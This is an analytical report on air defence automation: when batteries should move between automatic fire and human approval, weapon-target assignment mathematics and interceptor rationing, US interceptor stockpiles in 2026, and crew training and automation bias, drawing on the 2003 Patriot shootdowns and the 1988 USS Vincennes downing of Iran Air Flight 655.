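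Scharre thinks some failures will happen in any mode. He describes the 2003 shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for people to step in. The idea usefully warns against expecting any setting to be perfectly safe, but it makes the shootdowns sound less preventable than they were. People in the Army already knew about the unreliable IFF, the misclassified tracks and the risk of trusting automation too much.

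Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. A year later, Hawley credited the Army with adding oversight of firing decisions and teaching operators to question the computer's classifications, but reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not go as scripted.

### When to switch modes

The shootdowns and the model suggest some conditions for moving between automatic fire and human approval:

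| Condition | Favours automatic fire | Favours human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Ballistic missiles, or more fast missiles than people can approve | Possible aircraft, slow drones, a single ambiguous track |
| Friendly traffic | Area known to be clear | Jets returning, airliners flying, aircraft unaccounted for |
| IFF | Recently tested on known friends | Faulty, untested or missing codes |
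| Network | Working link and an independent warning of a launch | Link down, or several reports that may have the same cause |

The type of threat should come first, because it determines how much time there is to decide. A battery might fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require approval for supposed anti-radiation missiles, which are easier to confuse with jets. White's death shows that classifying a target as a ballistic missile is not enough by itself to justify automatic fire, because the computer can report one that does not exist. A satellite's detection of a launch would be good supporting evidence, since interference between Patriot radars could not produce it. But requiring it for every shot would leave the battery unable to fire automatically if the warning failed to arrive.

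Friendly traffic can change within minutes. Before switching to automatic, commanders should find out which aircraft are due to return and, if possible, divert them or hold them outside the firing area. They should also tell pilots which area to avoid. A Patriot crew that cannot reach anyone who knows the flight plans cannot treat an empty display as proof that the area is clear.

If the firing criteria include the lack of an IFF reply, a broken IFF set makes those criteria cover far more aircraft. The crew should turn off automatic fire against anything that could be an aircraft until they repair the set or find another reliable way to identify friends. They can still use automatic fire against objects whose speed and path no aircraft could match, provided the track is reliable.

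The conditions may conflict if a heavy attack arrives just after the network fails, when the crew most needs both automation and outside help. An Aegis captain could then restrict Auto-Special to fast tracks very close to the ship and require human approval for everything farther out. This would give friendly aircraft more time to identify themselves, but leave the ship fewer chances to hit a missile. A Patriot commander with coarser controls may have to choose between the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft and the risk of letting a missile through, or hand some of the targets to another battery.

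Someone also needs clear authority to make the change. Requiring a distant headquarters to approve every shot can make defence against ballistic missiles impossible, as the Air Force's restriction in 2003 nearly did. Headquarters can instead set the conditions for automatic mode in advance and let the battery commander or ship's captain decide whether they apply. Anyone on the crew who notices an unexpected friendly aircraft or a failed IFF set should be able to call for a halt. Only the commander should be able to order a return to automatic fire, because returning to it removes a protection.

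The order should state the mode as well as the launchers' readiness. A commander might say, "Semi-automatic, launchers to ready, do not fire." Each battery should repeat this back and report the mode shown on its own display. In 2003 this exchange would have taken a few seconds and would probably have revealed that the batteries were in automatic mode. An order to use automatic mode should expire after a set time or when the attack ends, so that a new watch does not inherit it while friendly jets are coming in to land.

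## Deciding which targets get the scarce interceptors

In any mode, the crew or the computer has to divide a limited number of interceptors among the targets. A battery that fires too many at the first missile may have none left for the fifth. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to allocate resources, have studied this since the 1950s as the weapon–target assignment problem.

### The basic problem

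Let *V*ⱼ be the harm that target *j* would do if it got through, and *k*ᵢⱼ the chance that interceptor *i* destroys it. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the crew sends interceptor *i* at target *j*, and 0 if not. If the shots are independent, a target gets through only when every interceptor sent at it misses, so the expected harm is

Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *k*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ)

The Π multiplies the miss chances for one target, and the Σ adds the results for all targets. The problem is to choose the assignments that minimize this total without using any interceptor twice.

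For example, a battery has three interceptors, each with a 70% chance of a hit, and faces two missiles. One would do 10 units of harm and the other 3:

| Sent at the missile worth 10 | Sent at the missile worth 3 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 + 3 = 3.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 + 0.27 = 3.27 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 0.08 = 10.08 |

A greedy rule finds the best split without a table. It assigns interceptors one at a time, each to the target where it prevents the most harm. The first goes to the larger missile, where it prevents 7 units of harm. A second interceptor there would prevent 2.1 units, the same as a first one at the smaller missile, so the next two are split between the missiles. If all the interceptors are equally effective against any given target, this rule always gives the best answer, because each extra interceptor at a target prevents less harm than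 the one before.

The greedy rule can fail when the interceptors differ. In one example, two missiles are worth 10 each. Interceptor A has a 90% chance of stopping the first missile and an 80% chance of stopping the second, while B has an 80% chance against the first and 10% against the second. The greedy rule sends A at the first missile, which leaves B to face the second, and the expected loss is 10. Sending A at the second missile and B at the first cuts the expected loss to 4.

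To be sure of the best plan, a computer has to consider combinations of assignments, and their number grows very quickly. Twenty different interceptors can be assigned to 20 targets in about 10²⁶ ways. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* described even 20 weapons against 20 targets as beyond the exact methods of the time.

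Newer methods skip most of the combinations. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, solved problems with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. Their method keeps a short list of promising groups of interceptors for each target and adds a new group only if it could improve the plan. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, ran it on an ordinary desktop computer:

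| Targets | Interceptors | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0.009 s |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 s |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 22 s |
| 5,000 | 7,500 | 1,169 s |

Increasing the number of interceptors by half made the 5,000-target problem take about 54 times as long to solve. But a ship or battery faces dozens of targets, not thousands, so computers can now plan a single salvo fast enough for combat.

Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proved that when identical interceptors are fired together at identical threats, the best plan is to spread them as evenly as possible. With 21 interceptors, 10 threats and an 80% hit chance per interceptor, even spreading lets through 3.7% of the threats on average, while random assignment lets through 17.4%. Batteries that pick targets without a data link may come close to random assignment, firing several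 interceptors at one missile and none at another.

### Firing once, checking and firing again

Suppose 20 missiles are coming and each interceptor again has a 70% chance of a hit. Firing two at every missile uses 40 interceptors, and on average 1.8 missiles get through. If there is time, the crew can instead fire one at each, check the results and fire again only at the missiles that survived. About 6 of the first 20 shots miss, so this uses 26 interceptors on average, 14 fewer than before, and the same 1.8 missiles get through.

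A radar that detects missiles earlier, or a crew that identifies them faster, can save ammunition by leaving time to check whether the first interceptor hit before firing a second. In the earlier time-budget example, the crew facing the 900 m/s missile had no time for this check and would have had to fire both interceptors together.

Because 26 is only an average, a ship with exactly 26 interceptors would run short in about 39% of such attacks. With 30, it would run short in about 2%.

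The check also has to be accurate. Falling debris can look like a surviving missile on radar. If the crew mistakes one hit in ten for a miss, it wastes 1.4 interceptors on average. Mistaking one miss in ten for a hit is more dangerous, because the crew never fires at those missiles again. The average number of missiles getting through then rises from 1.8 to about 2.2.

How much checking helps also depends on the odds. Pytlak and colleagues simulated attacks in which the defender either fired everything at once or fired in three rounds with a perfect check after each. They measured the total value of the targets that survived:

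| Interceptors | Targets | One salvo | Three rounds with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 400 | 400 | 2,458 | 1,269–1,332 |
| 20 | 80 | 3,492 | 3,478–3,531 |

When there were as many interceptors as targets, checking roughly halved the loss. When there were four targets for every interceptor, checking made no clear difference, because the best plan was to send each interceptor at a different target anyway. A badly outnumbered crew can therefore skip the check and concentrate on choosing the right targets.

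### Saving interceptors for a later wave

Pytlak and colleagues assumed that no new targets appear after the first round, and their program always used all its interceptors. A real crew has to consider whether another attack will come before more interceptors arrive.

A battery has three interceptors with a 70% hit chance, and one missile worth 3 is approaching. There is a 50% chance that two missiles worth 10 each will follow before any resupply, arriving together so that the crew has to fire everything it has left at once:

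| Interceptors fired now | Loss now | Loss later, if the second wave comes | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.95 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 13 | 6.77 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 20 | 10.08 |

The best choice is to fire one interceptor and accept a 30% chance that the first missile gets through. A second interceptor would prevent 0.63 units of harm if fired now, compared with 7 units if saved for a second wave that came. Firing it now makes sense only if the chance of a second wave is below 9%. A crew that ignored the possibility of a second wave would fire all three interceptors and more than double its expected loss.

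This calculation is a small example of dynamic programming. The computer starts with the last wave and finds the expected loss for each number of interceptors that might remain. It then uses those figures to choose how many to fire in the wave before, and so on back to the present.

In practice, the chance of another wave is hard to estimate because the enemy decides whether to send one. Intelligence about the enemy's remaining launchers helps, but an enemy who knows that the defenders are saving interceptors can launch more of its weapons in the first wave. Saved interceptors are also worth less if the battery may not survive to use them. A 50% chance of surviving until the second wave halves the expected benefit of saving an interceptor for that wave.

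### Dynamic programming, simple rules and learned methods

Dynamic programming gives the best possible policy if its inputs are right, but it has to evaluate every possible combination of surviving targets. Each added target doubles the number of combinations, so 20 targets have about a million and 40 have about a trillion.

Pytlak and colleagues avoid this by planning only for current targets. Their program plans all the remaining rounds as though every one of those targets will still be there, carries out the first round, checks which targets survived and plans again. The first plan took between 2 and 3 seconds with 400 targets and 400 interceptors, and about 0.03 seconds with 20 targets.

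Even simpler rules come close to the best policy. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, tested rules for a defender who can fire a fixed number of interceptors each round and then sees the results. A greedy rule chose each round's shots to give the highest chance of destroying all remaining threats. Another chose them to waste as few interceptors as possible. Each came within about 1% of the best policy for its own goal. Spreading fire evenly, regardless of which threats are harder to hit, stayed within 15% on average.

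These comparisons come from small problems with two to seven threats, because finding the exact answer for larger ones took too much computing. Chen and colleagues also require the defender to fire everything available in each round, so their results are of little help in deciding whether to save interceptors for later. Spreading interceptors evenly does worse when some threats are much harder to hit than others, but it doesn't require estimating hit chances, and Chen and colleagues recommend it when a crew has no good estimate.

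Their work also shows that the best plan depends on the goal. A commander defending several separate sites may want to minimise total harm, as in the basic formula. The captain of a ship that a single hit could sink needs the best chance of stopping every missile. In the three-interceptor example, sending two at the larger missile and one at the smaller gives a 64% chance of stopping both, and so does the reverse. The first plan is much better by the formula for total harm, but the two are equally good for a captain who must avoid any hit.

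The best allocation also depends on how many rounds of firing are left. Chen and colleagues found that, with two threats and plenty of time, it is best to fire all but one of the interceptors at the harder threat in the first round. The harder threat will probably need more attempts, and the crew can finish off the easier one later.

In reinforcement learning, a program plays through many simulated attacks and gradually adjusts its choices towards those that scored well. Most of the computing happens before the battle, so the trained program can assign interceptors quickly.

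In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained a reinforcement learning program to defend three zones with four weapons against 50 drones. In 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 40.7% of the maximum with the program and 52.1% with a hand-written rule that ranked drones by their explosive power, their distance from the zones, and the zones' size and value.

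This is a clear improvement over that rule, but the rule is not a strong baseline because it ignores where each weapon is already pointing, even though the simulated weapons take time to turn. The learned program received the weapons' angles as input and kept them locked on targets 67% of the time, against 53% for the rule. A better hand-written rule might close part of the gap. The simulation limits how fast the weapons can fire but not how much ammunition they have, so it does not test how to ration scarce interceptors.

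*A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) reports that its learned model outperforms selected exact and rule-based methods. An exact method that runs to completion finds the best possible answer, so a learned model can outperform it only on speed. Extra speed helps little on a problem that exact methods already solve in a hundredth of a second.

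Learned methods may be more useful where the problem is too complicated for a simple formula. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which applies a large language model to the task, notes that classical methods usually assign interceptors first, then calculate their flight paths. This keeps the calculation manageable but can miss better plans, because an interceptor's path affects its chance of hitting the target.

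The differences between these simulations and real combat matter more than the choice of method. Palmas's drones follow preset paths and never react to the defence, whereas Iran changed its methods during the 2026 war. Palmas leaves decoys, gaps in sensor coverage and live trials to future work. A program trained against one style of attack might do badly against another, and an enemy who learned how it picks targets could exploit that, for instance by making cheap drones resemble the ones it shoots first.

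### What happens when the numbers are wrong

An optimiser calculates as if its inputs were correct, so an error in them can both worsen its plan and make that plan look better than it is. In the earlier example of two missiles worth 10 and 3, if the computer's data give a 95% hit chance against the larger missile when the true figure is 70%, it assigns one interceptor to the larger missile and two to the smaller. It predicts a loss of 0.77, but the true expected loss is 3.27, which is 82% more than with the best plan.

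A wrong value can do similar damage. If the smaller missile carries a chemical warhead and is really worth 30, the computer's plan to send two interceptors at the larger missile and one at the smaller leaves an expected loss of 9.9. Reversing the split would reduce the expected loss to 5.7. If the smaller missile is a decoy worth nothing, the interceptor sent at it is wasted.

The 70% figure can also be right on average and still mislead. If one missile in ten manoeuvres in a way the interceptor cannot follow, and the hit chance against the rest is about 78%, a single shot still works 70% of the time overall. But two shots leave a 14% chance that the missile gets through, instead of 9%, and a third cuts this only to 11%. After two misses, there is a 69% chance that the missile is one the interceptor cannot hit, so the crew should switch to another type of interceptor if it has one.

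All of this assumes that every target is hostile. Pytlak and colleagues leave that judgement to an earlier step, and Chen and colleagues and Palmas include only attackers in their models. An efficient optimiser will therefore assign interceptors very efficiently to a friendly jet that somebody has labelled as a missile. One remedy is to build the doubt into the value. With *p* as the probability that a track is an attacker, *M* the harm of a missed attack and *W* the harm of a wrong shot, the value of destroying it is

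*V* = *p* × *M* − (1 − *p*) × *W*

If this value is negative, the track should get no interceptors. If a commander thinks a wrong shot is nine times as bad as a missed attack, the value is zero at *p* = 90%, the same threshold as in the first section. At 95% the value is about half of *M*, so an equally dangerous track that is certainly hostile should get interceptors first.

The simple greedy rules did about 1% worse than the best policy, while one wrong hit probability raised the loss by 82%. The 82% figure comes from an invented example, but a gap that large suggests planners would gain more from better data on hit probabilities than from a better algorithm.

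### American stocks in 2026

*Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in late July 2026, estimated that the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 THAAD interceptors. According to ABC News, the analysis found that as few as 759 of the most advanced Patriot type might be left. The THAAD stock had fallen by about half before the April ceasefire and then stayed level. CSIS also produced the estimate of Patriot losses cited in the first section.

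The real numbers are secret, so CSIS estimates them from budget documents and data from Gulf countries. A US official told ABC News that the estimates roughly reflect actual use. The Pentagon's chief spokesman did not give a figure but said the military "has everything it needs". A month later, officials described the shortage of American interceptors in Europe as "beyond critical", according to WPTF's *US Patriot missile stocks in Europe are ‘beyond critical’* (2026).

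Militaries can fire interceptors in a war much faster than factories can replace them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) reports that the United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 Patriots in the first five weeks of the war. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts production of the newest Patriot interceptor at about 650 a year, with half going to the United States. At that rate, replacing the interceptors fired in those five weeks would take more than two and a half years.

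| | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Current production per year | about 650 | 96 |
| Planned capacity per year | 2,000 | 400 |
| Interceptors requested in the 2027 budget | 3,203 | 857 |
| First deliveries from that request | May 2029 | mid-2029 |

In August the Pentagon announced agreements to triple production of Patriot interceptors and quadruple production of THAAD interceptors (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*). By October the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was also considering production in Europe, and an executive named the German company Diehl as a likely partner (Sprenger, 2026, *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*). New factories take years to build, though, and CSIS expects both stockpiles to take at least three years to return to prewar levels. Seventeen other countries use Patriot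 and are competing for the same output.

Interceptors are scarce partly because of how the United States buys them. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, written after the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, found that orders for THAAD and the Navy's SM-3 rose and fell sharply from year to year, which gave companies little reason to invest in more capacity. The price of one SM-3 version rose from about $9 million to nearly $24 million in three years, which CSIS calls an extreme case and links to uncertain funding. A THAAD interceptor costs about $15 million.

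### Firing policy under scarcity

CSIS warns that smaller stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions. Armed forces rarely publish their current shot doctrine, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether crews already fire fewer interceptors at each missile. But the options are simple to compare. With 800 interceptors and the same 70% hit chance:

| Shot doctrine | Missiles the stock can cover | Share getting through |
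|---|---|---|
| Two at each missile | 400 | 9% |
| One, then a second after a miss | about 615 | 9% |
| One at each missile | 800 | 30% |

American and partner forces intercepted about 1,500 ballistic missiles in the war. The second doctrine protects as well as the first, but it requires time for the check. The third makes the stock of interceptors last even longer, but it lets through more than three times as large a share of the missiles.

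Crews can also choose not to fire at some missiles. If 5 of the 20 missiles in the earlier attack are heading for empty desert, firing once and checking uses 19.5 interceptors on average instead of 26. Holding fire works well against ballistic missiles, whose paths are predictable, but is riskier against drones and cruise missiles, which can turn.

Cheaper interceptors help most when they take over the slow targets. Suppose the 20 targets are 15 drones and 5 ballistic missiles, and a cheap interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting a drone. Drones are slow enough that the crew can fire up to four times at each one, checking after each shot whether it hit. The crew would use about 28 cheap interceptors on the drones and 6.5 expensive ones on the missiles, instead of 26 expensive ones on everything. About 6% of the drones would get through, compared with 9% when the crew uses only expensive interceptors.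 This saves money if a cheap interceptor costs less than about 70% of the price of an expensive one.

Jamming and lasers could save still more interceptors. In *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, Atkinson and Kress model a defence that combines them with missiles. They judge it by the expected number of threats that get through and the expected number of interceptors used. Keeping these measures separate lets a commander see how many interceptors each improvement in protection requires.

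Comparing the price of an interceptor with the price of its target is less useful than considering what the interceptor could do later. A $15 million interceptor that stops a cheap drone from hitting a crowded barracks is well spent if nothing else can stop the drone. But when no replacement will arrive for three years, saving the interceptor for a later attack may be worth far more than $15 million.

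Using cheaper weapons on drones would leave more Patriots for ballistic missiles, but it would not solve the shortage of interceptors that can stop them. CSIS sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD for that job, because the Navy's ships can intercept ballistic missiles but are generally too far away.

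## Training and organising the crew

An air defence crew spends most of its time monitoring a computer that is usually right. The crew may need to overrule it only rarely, with seconds of warning. Engineers call this work supervisory control, and it takes different skills from aiming a weapon by hand. The US Navy and Army each began to study it seriously only after crews had killed people by mistake.

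### How automation changes the operator's job

Early anti-aircraft gunners found targets by sight and sound and fired at whatever threatened them. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how that job became one of managing a stock of missiles through a computer. It uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode roughly matches level five, and its automatic mode level six.

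Operators who only supervise tend to lose situation awareness, which means noticing what is around them, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Their skills also tend to fade, because the computer now does the work that kept them in practice. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a "Catch-22" in which engineers automate a task because they think a computer will do it better than people, then leave people to notice when the computer is wrong. Automation can therefore make training more demanding, although buyers often expect the opposite.

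Operators get little practice on the job at catching the computer's mistakes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a battery's computer makes five recommendations a week, including those in exercises, and one in a thousand is wrong. The 15 Patriot operators interviewed for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) had an average of 2.9 years' experience. In that time an operator would see about 750 recommendations and have a 47% chance of never seeing a wrong one. A more reliable computer would give the crew even less practice, because it would make fewer mistakes.

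### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists divide the mistakes that come from relying on automation into two kinds. An error of commission is following a wrong prompt although other available information contradicts it. An example would be a crew firing at a returning jet that the system had labelled a missile, even though a controller had just identified it correctly. An error of omission is failing to act because the computer gave no prompt, although other evidence called for action. An example would be a crew ignoring a lookout's report of a missile because no alarm had sounded.

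In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues measured errors of commission by giving pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe the experiment in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* and add that a later study by Mosier found more errors of omission among experienced pilots than among inexperienced ones, so experience does not guarantee that operators will avoid this kind of error.

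Calling an error "automation bias" also blames the operator, because it locates the fault in the operator's mind. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which people do not look at readily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they see the evidence and defer to the machine anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence. Both forms require that contrary evidence was available to the operator. They argue that if an operator had an unreasonable workload or no time to check, the error may not be automation bias.

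They count the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as automation bias, but by their own test this is doubtful for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had no data link and little evidence against the computer's classification. Hawley, who led the Army's study of those crews, traces the causes to much earlier decisions by software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he writes that the crews "did what they had been trained to do". He still uses the term automation bias, but treats it as a product of design and training. To use the term fairly, an investigator should first establish what contrary evidence the crew could see and how long they had to read it.

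### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, which the U.S. Department of Defense published with his superiors' comments as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Vincennes had recorded its radar and computer data on tape, so Fogarty's team could compare what the system held at each moment with what the crew said they had seen.

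Iranian small boats had fired on Vincennes's helicopter that morning, and at 10:13 local time the cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, opened fire on two groups of boats. Four minutes later the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. During the seven-minute flight, one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre.

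The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and USS Stark had been attacked only 14 months earlier.

As the track left the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. The airliner was sending an IFF code in Mode III, which airliners use but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used too. Then the supervisor's IFF display briefly showed a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner could not have sent it. The supervisor had pointed the display at the area around the airfield, and it stayed there unless an operator moved it by hand. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals farther than normal, so the code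 may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced that the track was an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

| Distance from the ship | What the system recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 34 nautical miles | Mode III code only | A code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 20 nautical miles | 10,000 ft, climbing | Descending |
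| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft, climbing | 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 ft, climbing, 385 knots | 7,800 ft, descending, 445 knots |

The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as text on individual consoles. Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the boats and relied on what people told him. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, called out range and falling altitude whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end was reportedly yelling. The circuit was meant for a few senior positions, but many others had joined it. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the reports without looking at the readout on his own console, and later testified that he had "no reason to doubt them".

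Some people doubted the identification. An officer on Vincennes saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and told the captain, Rogers, that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors judged that it was a regular civilian flight, but the officer they thought they had told did not recall hearing it. Sides's captain concluded separately that the aircraft was no threat to his ship.

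Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. The ships had been radioing warnings for several minutes without an answer. Fogarty found that the warnings' standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the Navy was calling. About 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft, Rogers decided to fire. Two missiles hit the aircraft inside its assigned airway, 8 nautical miles from the ship.

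### What Aegis knew and what the crew got wrong

The investigation does not support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The paper cites the comparison of Patriot and Aegis by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system held an accurate altitude, speed and IFF code, but people had to work out what these meant, and they applied both the "assumed enemy" and the F-14 labels.

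The crew believed a stray reading from one display and overlooked correct readings on others, so they did not simply distrust their equipment. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his computers.

Investigators could not fully explain the altitude reports. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously rejects information that does not fit. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached it independently.

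The timeline shows another possible cause, which is that the airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131. Two minutes before launch, an operator called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the identification supervisor remembered. Anyone who used the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's data. But the timeline records only one five-second look at that data, so this explanation is only a possibility.

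Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and might have been hostile even without the F-14 label. Crowe's argument suggests that the first label was important, because once the crew had assumed the aircraft was an enemy, they needed proof that it was not, and they were unlikely to find that in four minutes.

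The crew's mistakes also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first said the aircraft had been diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 mph. The tapes contradicted all three statements. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct. Crist sent the air-defence adviser a private letter of censure for failing to check his information, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. American officers were judging their own forces, and Iran did not supply the flight recorders, but the most damaging evidence against the crew came from the ship's own tapes.

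### When distrusting the machine kills

People can also cause deaths by overruling equipment that is working. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 launching from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle that will get the jet safely off the deck, and the Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick because adjusting the angle by hand makes a crash more likely.

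Whether a crew's doubts help depends on how well they separate good recommendations from bad. Let *P* be the share of the computer's recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the crew rejects, and *d* the share of right ones that they also reject. Overruling the computer reduces the number of errors only if

(1 − *P*) × *c* > *P* × *d*

If the computer is right 95% of the time and the crew catches 80% of its mistakes, rejecting more than about 4% of its correct recommendations causes more errors than it prevents. A crew that rejects 10% of them would prevent 4 errors per 100 recommendations and cause 9.5.

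A wrong shot and a missed attack may not be equally harmful. If every recommendation is to fire, and a commander considers a wrong shot nine times as bad, the crew could reject up to 38% of correct recommendations and still do less harm overall. If a missed attack is worse, the limit falls below 4%. "Trust the system" and "question the system" are both poor instructions unless the crew knows how often the computer is wrong in the situation they face.

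### Experiments with imperfect advice

In the same 2026 paper, Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft in a set of pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. They could use the shape of the wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst, both simulated, then usually offered an answer, and the cadets could change theirs. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under in nine countries who had attended university and done the same task in 2022.

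In the easier trials, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. (The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they include trials in which the advice was right.)

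This difference is large, but training may not explain it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for this. The groups also took part three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers who earned a small amount of course credit. The experiment did not test either group under fatigue, attack or distraction from shouting colleagues.

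Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than excessive trust. The 45% figure is probably misleading, because they counted anyone who did not switch to the AI's answer as rejecting it. Judging by the number of trials, this included people who had no need to switch because their first answer already agreed with the AI.

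Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Crews may therefore make good use of test results if someone tells them, for example, that a classifier is reliable against ballistic missiles but poor against low-flying jets.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose work Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found that the bias also tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. Crews may therefore need to be more sceptical of a display that recommends firing than of one that shows why a track looks like a missile.

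### What the Navy and the Army changed

After Vincennes, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how people make decisions under stress. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, summarise three results they considered relevant to Patriot. The quality of decisions depended mainly on situation awareness, which required deep technical and tactical knowledge, so a better display could not make up for a poorly trained operator. Aegis crews needed to practise adapting to situations their drills did not cover. They also had to train as teams, because competent individuals can still work badly together. On Vincennes, the adviser's console held the correct altitude, but he and the coordinator had no habit of checking it before the captain acted.

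After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's own board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for relying on "rote drills" instead of practising "high-level judgment". Drills suit tasks with fixed steps, such as setting up a launcher, but they help much less when a crew has to decide whether a track is real, whose it is and whether the computer has misclassified it. Hawley estimates in Armed Forces Journal that even ordinary competence takes several years of full-time work.

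The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". But Hawley and Mares found the same weaknesses when soldiers prepared to test new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006. The soldiers completed their training events without reaching the required performance.

By 2011, the Army's reforms had mixed results:

| What Hawley's team proposed or helped develop | What happened |
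|---|---|
| Weapon Safe, a setting that keeps launchers ready but makes an operator consent to each engagement | The Army added it to Patriot |
| Separate training equipment, to supplement the trainer built into Patriot | Units could acquire it |
| Deliberate practice, in which experts coach crews through repeated, focused exercises | A trial with an operational unit went well, but the Army did little to adopt it |
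| Keeping people in crew positions long enough to become expert | The personnel system kept moving them |

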